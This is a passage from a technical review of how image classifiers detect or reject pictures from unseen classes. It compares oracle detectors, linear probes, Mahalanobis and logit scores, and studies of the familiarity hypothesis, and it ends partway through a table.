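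A forest can also miss information that the features contain. Garrepalli tried a variant with one output for each known class and one more for all the unseen classes together. On CIFAR-10 features from a network trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, the two-way forest reached an AUROC of 0.895 and the variant reached 0.786. On CIFAR-100, the variant did slightly better than the two-way forest. The maximum logit of the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.767, so the gap due to the score is 0.128 with the two-way forest and 0.019 with the variant, although the features are the same. An oracle's AUROC is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the information in the features.

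The gap of 0.082 due to the features may also be too wide. Garrepalli describes training the oracle network on the training, validation and test pictures together, whereas Dietterich mentions only that it trained on all classes. Networks can memorise the pictures they train on, so this one may separate its test pictures more cleanly than it would separate new ones, which would make the score of 0.987 too high. Some of the gap is probably real, though. When Garrepalli also trained the ordinary network to reconstruct its pictures, still without any unseen classes, the oracle detector's score rose from 0.905 to 0.983, although Dietterich cautioned that labelled test data had guided the tuning of this extra task.

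If the CIFAR-100 oracle network also trained on its test pictures, its AUROC of 0.809 is surprisingly low, because a network that had memorised them should separate known from unseen classes almost perfectly. Either the network had not fitted the pictures well, or the forest could not separate 20 unseen classes scattered among 80 known ones. The AUROC is also only 0.020 above the other figure of 0.789, and their 95% intervals (±0.011 each) overlap.

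The description of the CIFAR-100 samples can't be quite right either. Garrepalli reports adding as many unseen pictures as known ones to both the validation and the test set. Each set holds a fifth of the known pictures, or 9,600, so the two together would need 19,200 unseen pictures, but the 20 unseen classes contain only 12,000 (600 each). The samples must have been smaller than described, or they overlapped. An overlap would have helped the forest, because it would have been trained on some of its test pictures.

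Garrepalli's classifiers were not very accurate. They correctly classified about 86% of known-class test images on CIFAR-10 and about 56% on CIFAR-100, where Garrepalli put the best published results at around 75%. On CIFAR-10, Vaze and colleagues scored 0.936 using the maximum logit, with a different network and training recipe. Garrepalli's oracle detector scored 0.905, even with labelled examples of the unseen classes. The class splits differed, but the comparison suggests that the lower score reflects how these encoders were built and trained more than any general limit on learning from six classes.

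### Linear probes on ImageNet networks

In a 2025 critique of detection methods, Li and colleagues probed larger classifiers trained on the thousand ImageNet classes. They used two residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), which cut a picture into patches and process them together. The unseen pictures came from ImageNet-OOD (classes from the wider ImageNet collection that don't overlap with the thousand), iNaturalist (photographs of living things) and Textures (surfaces and patterns such as stripes).

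Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on labelled features from pictures of known and unseen classes. The probe computes a weighted sum of each picture's features. They tested it on held-out features, and on the harder datasets even this probe could not separate the two groups cleanly.

They then divided the error of the Mahalanobis score into parts. Write $A_{\text{Maha}}$ for the score's AUROC, $A_{\text{probe}}$ for the probe's, and $A_{\text{sel}}$ for the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score when it uses only feature directions selected with the help of the unseen pictures. Then

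$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{probe}}) + (A_{\text{sel}} - A_{\text{Maha}}) + (A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{sel}}).$$

Li and colleagues attribute the first term to indistinguishable features, which don't separate known pictures from unseen ones. The middle term is the error caused by irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance without helping to separate the groups. The last term is the remaining error. With made-up values of 0.75 for the ordinary score, 0.86 after selection and 0.92 for the probe, the total error of 0.25 would consist of 0.08 from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant ones and 0.06 from other causes.

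To select the directions, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the features of known and unseen classes together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose the number that gave the highest AUROC. Using only these directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the score and the probe.

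Li and colleagues call the error from indistinguishable features irreducible, arguing that no feature-based method could remove it, but a linear probe can't establish that. Dietterich had warned that the information in Garrepalli's networks was not easily available to linear models, and a forest or a small neural network might separate pictures that a linear probe cannot. This error is better understood as an upper estimate of what the encoder has lost. The objection doesn't affect the selection experiment, which compares the Mahalanobis score with itself.

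Two established variants of the Mahalanobis approach are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only known pictures. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the centre of all known pictures, and ViM combines features with logits. On ImageNet-OOD, both variants gave the vision transformers little improvement or made them worse. Directions selected using the unseen pictures performed better than both variants on all four networks.

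#### Dogs that look like cats

Li and colleagues trained a small network, a ResNet-18, on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified pictures of these known classes with 95% accuracy, but its Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from them barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Dogs covered the cats in a plot of the network's features, but the plot used only the two leading principal components.

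Their explanation is that the network never learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because features that dogs share, such as fur, four legs and a face, are enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. This is plausible, but neither the plot nor the score can establish it. With three known classes, training tends to push the class differences into a single plane, as in the neural collapse example. The two leading components are likely to lie close to that plane, where dogs would overlap with cats even if other directions separated them well. The Mahalanobis score uses the other directions, but it can miss a difference that a probe would find. An oracle detector trained on the dogs would show whether the encoder had lost the distinction.

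### Better scores without unseen samples

Some of the information that scores leave unused can be recovered using only pictures from known classes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced one common failure of the Mahalanobis score to the length of the feature vectors. In the SwinV2-B network, pictures with short feature vectors got small distances whether their class was known or not, so the detector accepted many pictures from unseen classes. Rescaling the vectors to length one removed most of this effect and lowered FPR95 from 41.6% to 26.7%.

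Müller and Hein repeated the test on 44 ImageNet networks. The rescaling lowered this error rate from 42.5% to 34.9% on average and helped all but three networks, which counts against the view that scores built from known classes have little room to improve. But a ResNet-50 got worse, from 49.5% to 52.0%, and two vision transformers trained only on the thousand ImageNet classes with a particular recipe hardly changed (49.3% to 49.2% for the smaller, 49.6% to 48.0% for the larger). Li and colleagues studied these same architectures, though perhaps not the same trained weights, so the rescaling may do little for some of the networks behind their argument.

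Using the covariance matrix can also make detection worse. In the example with shrunken wings, dividing by a small variance made a faint signal detectable. But in a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they gradually moved the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. In this network, the directions in which known pictures vary little seem to have contributed more noise than information about the unseen classes.

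*COSTARR* (2025) describes another way logits can leave information unused. The last layer gives each class many weights close to zero, which the paper calls attenuation. If a feature responds to wings with a value of 5 but has a weight of 0.01 for truck, it adds only 0.05 to the truck logit, even though 5 may be far outside the normal range for trucks. The paper's open-set recognition method therefore combines the features before this weighting with the same features after it.

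A network's earlier layers also contain useful information. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) takes scores that normally use only the final features and adds a measure of how a picture's features change from layer to layer. In 152 test cases that left room for improvement, this lowered FPR95 by 8.75 percentage points on average for a nearest-neighbour score, and by 4.33 points even for Mahalanobis++. The benefit was smallest, at 2.69 points, for a score that already pools several layers. It also varied between networks of the same depth. With the nearest-neighbour score, FPR95 fell by about 21 points for one 12-block vision transformer and about 10 for another.

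This result shows a limit of the oracle studies, which probed only the features just before the last layer. Differences missing from those features may still be present in earlier layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, for recognizing known classes under covariate shift, probes on the best intermediate layer generally did better than probes on the last one across six datasets. Rejecting unseen classes is a different problem, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, but it gives a reason to expect that a detector with access to all layers could use more information than Garrepalli's oracle found.

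### Information that only a probe can use

In Garrepalli's CIFAR-10 experiment, the imperfect score lowers AUROC by 0.129 and the features lower it by 0.082 or somewhat less. For Li and colleagues' vision transformers, irrelevant features explain nearly all of the error that the linear probe avoids. Encoders trained on known classes seem to lose some information about unseen classes, especially those close to the known ones, but they keep much more than the usual scores use. A better score may not be able to recover all of that remaining information without examples of the unseen classes.

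A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there is one known class, whose features scatter independently with a variance of 1 in each of $d$ directions. Airplanes scatter in the same way, but their average lies a distance $\delta$ away, along a single direction that responds to wings. A probe trained on airplanes can find this direction and ignore the others. A distance score has to add up the squared deviations in all $d$ directions. If all the scatter is bell-shaped, the two AUROCs are

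$$A_{\text{probe}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad A_{\text{distance}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d+\delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$. With 512 features and a shift of 3, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and the distance score only 0.58. The squared distance of a known picture averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and wings add just 9 to it. They disappear in the ordinary variation of the other 511 directions.

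If someone who knows about the wings keeps only 32 directions, including the one that responds to wings, the AUROC of the distance score rises to about 0.76. If the 32 directions leave that one out, the AUROC drops to 0.5. The right selection therefore helps a great deal, but it can't be determined from the known pictures, because they scatter equally in every direction.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proved a more general version of this point. The proof assumes that unseen inputs have the same covariance as known ones and differ only in their mean. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score then depends on the size of the difference in means, measured relative to that covariance, but not on its direction. A probe can use the direction that separates known from unseen inputs because it is trained on labelled examples of both, while a detector fitted only to known inputs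 has no access to the unseen mean.

Feature directions that help detect one kind of unseen picture can make another kind harder to detect. Li and colleagues computed the 32 leading directions of ViT-S/16 features from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together. With these directions, the Mahalanobis score got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but significantly worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

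*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reaches a compatible result from theory. It treats constructing features for detection as an optimisation problem and finds that the best features depend on the assumed distribution of unseen inputs. A detector built only from known classes also relies on such an assumption, even if its designer never states it. The Mahalanobis score, for example, works best when unseen inputs deviate in directions where known inputs vary little.

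The gap between a linear probe and distance-based scores varies a lot in practice. Balachandran fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unseen collection. A linear probe on the features had an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had 0.635. For a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts without the Mac hardware group, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.57. These were the extreme cases. In most of Balachandran's other tests with closely related classes, the probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.10 higher, and for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers the two were practically equal. All the image networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so their features were richer than those of a classifier trained only on its known classes.

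Another of Balachandran's experiments shows that distance scores can detect a class poorly even when a linear probe separates it well. In 20 tests on image classifiers, Balachandran treated a class or group of classes from the classifier's training set as unseen. Linear probes separated it from the rest with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, as expected for classes the network had learned to recognise. When the data used to fit the distance scores still included samples of these classes, the better score reached an AUROC of only 0.25 to 0.78. Removing those samples, without changing the network, raised this to 0.81 to 1.00.

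The figures in that experiment are low because the distance scores correctly treated a familiar class as familiar. A probe can separate trucks from cats and dogs as easily as airplanes from all three. Its success shows that a class has recognisable features, but the person who trained the probe supplied the label "unseen". A detector without that label needs some other sign that airplanes are new, such as an unusual distance from the known classes or a lack of the features those classes normally produce.

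## What closed-set networks respond to in unseen classes, and whether higher accuracy helps

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argued that the maximum logit is low for unseen classes mainly because they lack features the network has learned for the known classes, not because the network detects anything new. For example, a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks would reject an airplane because the picture lacks features such as a cab and a cargo box. As in the neural collapse example, the encoder would not need to represent wings.

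### Missing features

Suppose the last layer gives the truck class a weight of 1.5 for a wheel feature, 1.5 for a cargo-box feature and −1 for a wing feature. A truck with activations of 2, 2 and 0 gets a logit of 6, and an airplane with activations of 1, 0 and 1 gets 0.5. The airplane's weaker truck features account for 4.5 of the 5.5 difference, and its wing feature accounts for only 1. If the encoder had no wing feature, the airplane's logit would be 1.5, still far below the truck's.

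Consistent with this, unseen classes often produce shorter feature vectors, and Vaze and colleagues found that length alone was a remarkably good rejection score on the CIFAR-10 split. Dietterich and Guyer examined why the vectors are shorter. In their network, trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, known-class pictures activated an average of about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while unseen-class pictures activated about 6. Unseen-class pictures had fewer active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

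But unseen classes don't always produce shorter feature vectors. *COSTARR* points out that PostMax, a successful earlier method, divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector because its developers observed longer vectors for unseen classes. Length is therefore an unreliable sign of familiarity, but longer vectors don't refute the familiarity hypothesis, since an airplane could lack truck features and still activate others strongly.

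### The blurring experiment

Fewer active features could also mean that the network responds differently to the background. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, trains, boats and bicycles, and held out seven, including cats, buses, cars and motorbikes. Because the collection was small, they added matching pictures from ImageNet to the training set. They then copied each picture and blurred the object in the copy, leaving the background sharp.

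Write $f_j(x)$ for feature $j$ of picture $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ for the copy with the blurred object. The average effect of blurring on that feature, over the $N_k$ pictures of class $k$, is

$$O_{jk} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \left(f_j(x_i) - f_j(\tilde{x}_i)\right).$$

Dietterich and Guyer called a feature a presence feature if $O_{jk}$ is above 0.02, which means it responds to something present in the object. They called it an absence feature if $O_{jk}$ is below −0.02, which means its activity rises when the object disappears. The last layer can give either kind a positive or a negative weight for the class, so there are four types.

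They then took an unseen-class picture and compared its highest logit with the average for known pictures of the class that the network had chosen. With $\bar{f}_{jk}$ for the average activation of feature $j$ in that class, the feature lowers the logit by

$$\delta_j(x) = w_{kj}\left(\bar{f}_{jk} - f_j(x)\right).$$

The table gives the sums of these drops for the unseen-class picture with the lowest maximum logit.

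| Feature type | Activity when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.05 |

Positive presence features, such as a dog feature that counts towards "dog", accounted for 83% of the total drop. They also explained nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 unseen-class pictures. Their effect reversed among the pictures with the highest maximum logits, which activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known picture did, so the detector would accept them. Likely examples in this split are cats that resemble dogs and buses that resemble trains.

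The experiment's sums leave out some features. For example, a feature that responds only to television screens wouldn't change when someone blurs a dog, so it belongs to none of the four types. The detector's accuracy closely followed the effect of the positive presence features, which limits how much the omitted features could contribute but doesn't rule out a contribution.

The second gap concerns why the activations are weak. Vaze and colleagues explained short feature vectors by their effect on the loss. A longer vector lowers the loss when the network is right, but for a confusing picture, a shorter one limits the loss if the network is wrong. If a network weakened all its features whenever a picture was hard to classify, the features with the largest contributions would shrink the most, and these are mainly the positive presence features. The experiment therefore can't easily distinguish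 an airplane that lacks specific truck features from one whose features are all weakened because it is hard to classify.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation in each of its four blocks. The early blocks responded to the six unseen classes much as they did to the known ones, and differences appeared only in later blocks. Pictures of house numbers, which look quite unlike CIFAR-10 pictures, produced different activations in the early blocks but activations closer to those of the known classes in later blocks. The final features may therefore obscure evidence of novelty that is present in earlier blocks, at least for pictures with unusual colours and textures.

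### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer predicted from their hypothesis that the maximum logit would do better than the Mahalanobis score, because it uses only the features that the classifier learned to use for each class, while the Mahalanobis score uses every feature for every class. The maximum logit did better on all five datasets they tried.

| Dataset | Known and unseen classes | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | DICE |
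|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 | 0.738 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 | 0.771 |
| ImageNet, distant classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet, close classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.733 |

The figures are AUROCs. The wide gap fits the hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it, because the Mahalanobis score can fail for other reasons. Müller and Hein used rescaling experiments to trace much of its error to differences in vector length, and linear probes have detected differences between known and unseen classes that distance scores miss.

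The results for DICE, in the last column, may be more informative. This method, by Sun and Li, sets 90% of the last layer's weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and keeps those that on average add most to a class's logit. It did almost as well as the maximum logit on every dataset. If negative evidence from new features were important, removing every negative weight should have lowered the score by more than 0.043, the largest drop observed. DICE also combines the logits differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

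### Predicted failures

A detector that rejects objects because they lack familiar features should also reject a known object when those features are hidden. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with their blurred pictures. The AUROC was 0.671 when pictures of both known and unseen classes were sharp. It fell to 0.540, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when they blurred only the known objects. The blur removed nearly all detail inside the outline, so it resembles extreme occlusion, and partial occlusion would presumably lower the AUROC less.

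The opposite failure occurs when a picture contains objects from both a known and an unseen class. If a truck (known) stands next to an airplane (unseen), the truck activates all the truck features, so the maximum logit is high and the detector accepts the picture. Dietterich and Guyer didn't test this case. They suggested locating each object and scoring it separately, which requires an object detector that can locate objects from classes it wasn't trained on. They also expected that small, deliberate changes to a picture could raise one logit enough to hide an unseen class.

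They suspected that this weakness comes with learning from data that lack the unseen classes. They compared it to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines. Afterwards the kittens hardly reacted to lines in the direction they had never seen. The analogy is suggestive but limited, because a network that has learned thousands of features from ordinary photographs was trained on much more varied images than the kittens saw, and probes show that its features can separate many unseen classes.

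### Unseen species close to known ones

Unseen classes that share most of their features with a known class should be the hardest to reject. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained one set of networks on photographs of 745 bird species and another on photographs of 1,501 insect species. All the networks started from random weights, so they couldn't have learned the unseen species from an earlier dataset. The researchers grouped the unseen species by the number of steps up the biological tree to an ancestor shared with a training species. An unseen species one step away belongs to the same genus as a known one, while a species four steps away is still a bird or an insect but belongs to a different order.

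At a distance of one step, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Lang and colleagues call the confident acceptance of close relatives the "familiarity trap". Detection generally improved with distance, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, but the furthest group, plants and fungi, was harder to reject than the second-furthest. Lang and colleagues suggested that plants were already familiar to the networks because they often appear in the background of bird and insect pictures.

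No score was best at every distance. The maximum logit did best from one to six steps, but disagreement among five separately trained networks was a better sign of novelty for plants and fungi. For birds at one step, five networks together reached 0.701 with the maximum logit, 0.670 with disagreement and 0.641 with the distance to the nearest training picture.

Networks trained to name species rejected unseen birds better than networks trained only on broader groups, even when the unseen birds belonged to a different family or order. Features common to all ducks are enough to recognise a duck, but telling duck species apart requires finer features, which apparently also help the network reject unseen birds that aren't ducks.

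Lang and colleagues then tried to free the networks from the trap. They reasoned that features shared by a whole genus make an unseen member look familiar, and that features specific to each species would help. They added extra outputs that predicted the genus, family and other broader groups, and trained the encoder to make these predictions fail. With $L_0$ for the cross-entropy on species and $L_t$ for that on broader group $t$, the encoder minimises

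$$L_0 - \lambda \sum_{t \ge 1} L_t,$$

while the extra outputs try to make each $L_t$ as small as possible. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder works against them. For comparison, they also trained networks in the ordinary way to predict the broader groups along with the species. These are the results for unseen species one step away, averaged over five networks.

| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: AUROC | Insects: accuracy | Insects: AUROC |
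|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 67.4% | 0.680 | 82.9% | 0.753 |
| Encoder helps predict broader groups | 66.6% | 0.693 | 82.3% | 0.766 |
| Encoder hinders prediction of broader groups | 67.6% | 0.699 | 82.7% | 0.766 |

Hindering the broader predictions raised the AUROC by 0.019 for birds and 0.013 for insects, but helping them raised it almost as much for birds and by the same amount for insects. With five networks combined, hindering gave a more clearly higher AUROC than helping for birds (0.727 versus 0.711) and a slightly higher one for insects (0.795 versus 0.792). The evidence that species-specific features cause the improvement is therefore weak. Hindering also consistently worsened the rejection of more distant species, so someone using this method would have to know which kind of unseen class to expect.

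*Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy* (2025) does the opposite, using the class hierarchy to make a model more sensitive to subtle differences between similar classes.

### Features that the last layer ignores

A duck from an unseen class might share the features that count towards the mallard logit but differ from mallards in features that the last layer gives almost no weight. *COSTARR* is designed to use these low-weight features. According to its attenuation hypothesis, training makes the weights small because features that identify one class are of little use for another.

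The method works on an already trained network. It finds the class $k$ with the highest logit, multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, and places the weighted features next to the original ones in one long vector:

$$c_k(x) = \left[f(x),\; f(x) \odot w_k\right].$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. From the correctly classified training pictures of class $k$, the method computes the average vector $\bar{c}_k$. The score is then

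$$s(x) = \lambda_{\max}(x) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c_k(x)^\top \bar{c}_k}{\lVert c_k(x) \rVert\, \lVert \bar{c}_k \rVert}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(x)$ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second factor measures whether the vector points in the usual direction for its class. A picture gets a high score only if its logit is high and its whole pattern of features is typical.

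For one ImageNet class in the large vision network Hiera-H, pictures that belonged to the class had an average logit of 8.96, while the pictures from unseen classes that the network most confidently put in it averaged 8.14. Their *COSTARR* scores were 0.647 and 0.369, a proportionally much wider gap. This class was used as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

The main tests covered five networks trained on ImageNet. The next table shows the three for which *COSTARR* also reports results with parts of the method removed. The unseen images come from NINCO, a dataset designed to contain no ImageNet classes. The scores are areas under the open-set classification rate curve, which also reflects classification errors.

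| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Original features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both kinds of features, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full *COSTARR* | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

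The full method does best on all three networks, and *COSTARR* reports that its advantage over other methods is statistically significant across networks and test collections. A score computed after training can therefore detect unseen classes considerably better than the maximum logit does from the same features, which agrees with the oracle experiments.

The reason for *COSTARR*'s gain is less certain than the gain itself. In Hiera-H, the weighted features alone reach 0.807, compared with 0.706 for the maximum logit. Both use the same products of features and weights. The logit adds them up, while *COSTARR* compares their pattern with the usual pattern for the class. Most of the improvement in this network therefore comes from that comparison and can't come from recovering features that small weights suppress. Including the original features as well adds only 0.002.

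The ResNet-50 results support the attenuation hypothesis more strongly, since the original features reach 0.681 and the weighted ones only 0.365. But the reduced versions also choose the class by similarity instead of by the highest logit, so wrong labels for known pictures may explain some of the difference. A more direct test would compute a score only from features with weights near zero for the chosen class and check whether it separates known from unseen pictures.

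### The case for simply training a better classifier

If detectors mainly recognise familiar features, a network that learns the known classes better should also reject unseen ones better. Vaze and colleagues made the strongest case for this. They trained an ordinary classifier and two versions of ARPL, an open-set method, on the standard small benchmarks. ARPL gives each class a point in feature space that represents everything unlike the class, and trains the network to keep the class's features away from that point. They measured closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class test pictures classified correctly. Across methods and datasets, its correlation with AUROC was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

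They then improved an ordinary classifier step by step on TinyImageNet. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, and every AUROC uses the maximum logit. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple random cropping | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, smoother reduction of the learning rate | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random changes to the pictures | 79.8% | 0.766 |
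| 600 epochs, gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Most earlier papers reported an AUROC of 0.577 for the ordinary classifier on this benchmark. Vaze and colleagues traced this figure to networks trained for only 30 epochs. Much of the apparent progress of special methods had come from comparing them with an undertrained baseline.

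With better training and the maximum logit as its score, the ordinary classifier set new records on four of the six standard benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues gave the same improvements to ARPL with generated "confusing" samples, the two methods had practically identical average AUROCs over the six benchmarks (0.945 and 0.946). This shows that the special losses of that time added little once the ordinary classifier was properly trained, though it doesn't prove that features learned from known classes hold all the useful information.

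The pattern also appeared in larger networks trained on ImageNet. Across several architecture families, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was 0.99 for close classes and 1.00 for distant ones. A vision transformer did better than expected from its accuracy, but its earlier training had included the supposedly unseen classes.

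#### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues worried that networks could do well on the old benchmarks without distinguishing kinds of object. A network trained on four kinds of vehicle, for example, might reject bees and porcupines because of colours and backgrounds. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore includes three datasets that each cover a single category: 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants. It also includes the distant and close ImageNet classes used above.

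People had labelled each bird picture for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues computed how often each attribute occurs in each species, then sorted the unseen species by their similarity to the known ones. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 for the least similar birds and 0.793 for the more similar ones. For aircraft, the figures were 0.907 and 0.823. ARPL's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower on birds and aircraft. On ImageNet it was slightly higher, at 0.793 for the least similar classes and 0.740 for the more similar ones, compared with 0.787 and 0.728 for the maximum logit.

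*COSTARR* cites a finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that more than 40% of the unseen ImageNet splits overlap with the thousand known classes, which is a serious flaw. If a network correctly recognizes a known object that the split labels as unseen, its answer is counted as an error. This affects the ImageNet correlations of Vaze and colleagues and later studies that use the same images.

### Where the relation breaks down

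Three years after Vaze and colleagues' first results, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, reported the opposite relation for large datasets, where methods with higher accuracy were worse at detection. This finding rests on little evidence, since they give it one sentence and compared only a few training methods, including outlier exposure. The caption of the accompanying plot also describes a different comparison, between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection.

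Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide a much better test in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks that were trained on the same ImageNet pictures and differed only in training method. They applied 21 rejection scores to each network and tested them on eight image collections, ranging from classes close to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

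Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, about 76%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, so in practice higher accuracy stopped helping on average. Most of the networks below 76% had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network better at resisting deliberately altered pictures but somewhat less accurate. The positive correlation below 76% therefore reflects this unusual kind of training more than a general improvement in classifiers.

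Results varied widely between the scores in this average. Above 76% accuracy, performance fell markedly for ReAct and SCALE, which modify activations and seem tuned to ordinary ResNet-50s, but hardly changed for GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers. The kind of unseen picture explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and score explained 21%, far more than either the network or the score did alone.

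Krumpl and colleagues think this resolves the disagreement. Vaze and colleagues compared many architectures using only a few scores, so accuracy increased with network capacity. Wang and colleagues studied a narrow set of highly accurate networks, which leaves out the rising part of the curve. Krumpl and colleagues' conclusion applies mainly to ResNet-50, although they report that a preliminary check on vision transformers agreed.

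### Accuracy as a cause

A correlation between accuracy and AUROC can arise even if the network learns nothing that bears on unseen classes. Misclassified known pictures tend to get low softmax scores, so a detector easily confuses them with unseen ones. Let $a$ be the accuracy, and let $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ be the AUROCs for correctly and wrongly classified known pictures against the same unseen ones. Then

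$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1 - a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Krumpl and colleagues found that the maximum softmax probability separated known-class pictures from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 0.907 when the known-class pictures were classified correctly and 0.677 when they were misclassified. At these values, an increase in accuracy from 64% to 84% would raise the overall AUROC from 0.824 to 0.870, even though the scores for unseen pictures stayed the same. With GRAM, both averages were 0.897, so the same increase in accuracy would have no effect.

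This can't be the whole explanation, so better training must also change the scores in other ways. Vaze and colleagues found that AUROC rose by 0.134 over the same range of accuracy on TinyImageNet, although the datasets and scores differ. Krumpl and colleagues also saw the rise and later decline when they counted only correctly classified known pictures.

The training changes on TinyImageNet suggest that higher accuracy does not directly raise AUROC. The longer first stage of training raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and AUROC by 0.052. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 0.046, about seven times as much per point of accuracy. Both changes strengthen the correlation because they raise accuracy and AUROC together, but they probably affect the features in different ways.

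Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures with correspondingly blended labels, can raise accuracy while making detection worse. When Wang and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC on six outside collections fell from 0.944 to 0.866. They suggested that blended labels reduce the largest activations, on which this score depends. On tests with held-out classes, however, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907.

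Lang and colleagues went furthest in separating accuracy from detection. As they trained the encoder more strongly to hide broader biological groups, the AUROC for detecting unseen bird species from known genera rose while accuracy on the known species fell. Beyond a certain point the AUROC fell too, probably because the network no longer recognised the known species well enough.

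## Separating new classes from one another versus rejecting them

Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks is given pictures of airplanes and boats. The features it computes for them may differ enough from those of the known classes for a detector to reject both. The features may also differ enough between airplanes and boats for someone to sort the pictures into two new classes after labelling a few of each. Researchers describe both abilities as generalising to unseen classes, though features can be good for one and useless for the other. Telling new classes apart is usually called transfer.

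The term "open set" can refer to separating new classes from one another or to rejecting them. Pereira, Joly and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification*, use "open set problem" for classifying new classes. They trained a network on eight CIFAR-10 classes, then gave its last layer a weight vector for each of the other two by averaging the features of labelled pictures. The network told the two new classes apart with 85% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy on pictures of the new classes fell to 50% when it had to choose among all ten. Neither figure measures rejection, because the network already had an output for each new class.

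### Measuring transfer and rejection

To measure transfer, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features, using only labelled pictures of the new classes. The transfer error is the share of held-out pictures of those classes that the classifier mislabels. A detector gets no labelled examples of the new classes and has to rely on a rejection score. Its error is commonly measured by FPR95, which is 95% for a detector that accepts pictures at random, so a value near 95% means the score barely separates new classes from known ones.

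Features that separate new classes from one another may not help reject them, and vice versa. In the earlier example of neural collapse, a typical truck gets a truck logit of 6, and the third coordinate has no effect on the logits. Suppose wings make that coordinate positive and a hull makes it negative.

| Airplane features | Boat features | Highest logit of both | Telling them apart | Rejecting both by logit |
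|---|---|---|---|---|
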